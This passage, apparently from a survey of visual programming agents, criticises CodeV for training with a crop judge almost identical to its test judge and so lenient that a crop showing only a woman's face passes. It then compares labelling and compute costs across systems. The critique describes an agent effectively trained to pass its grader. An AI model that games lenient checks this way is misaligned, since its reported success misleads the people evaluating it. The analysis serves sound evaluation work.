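*CodeV* has a similar weakness. It uses different models to judge the crops in training and testing, but they apply almost the same criterion, so the agent is in effect trained to pass the test. The criterion is also lenient. For example, one question asks which side of a woman a mailbox is on, and the agent's first crop shows only the woman's face and a wall. That crop should pass under GPT-4o's instructions because the question mentions the woman. The intervention tests don't depend on this judgement, and they show a much smaller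 effect.

### Labels and computing

Ready-made modules need few new labels. VisProg uses a handful of example programs, and VDebugger's training pairs come from answers already in existing datasets. VisualCoding used 1,474 labelled questions for 69 task families, or about 21 per family. By comparison, the breakdowns used for the jointly trained NLVR2 networks' programs cost about $5,400, and the most faithful of those networks also needed GQA's labelled boxes. Some of the work for ready-made modules was just done earlier, since their models also had to learn from data that someone collected.

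CodeV uses computing instead of human labels for crops. Its two training stages took 255 and 288 GPU-hours on eight H200 chips, nearly three days in total. The second stage had 200 steps, each with 256 questions and eight attempts per question, for about 410,000 attempts. Having people check one crop per attempt would have cost about $82,000 at $0.20 each, the price Wolfson and colleagues paid per intermediate answer.
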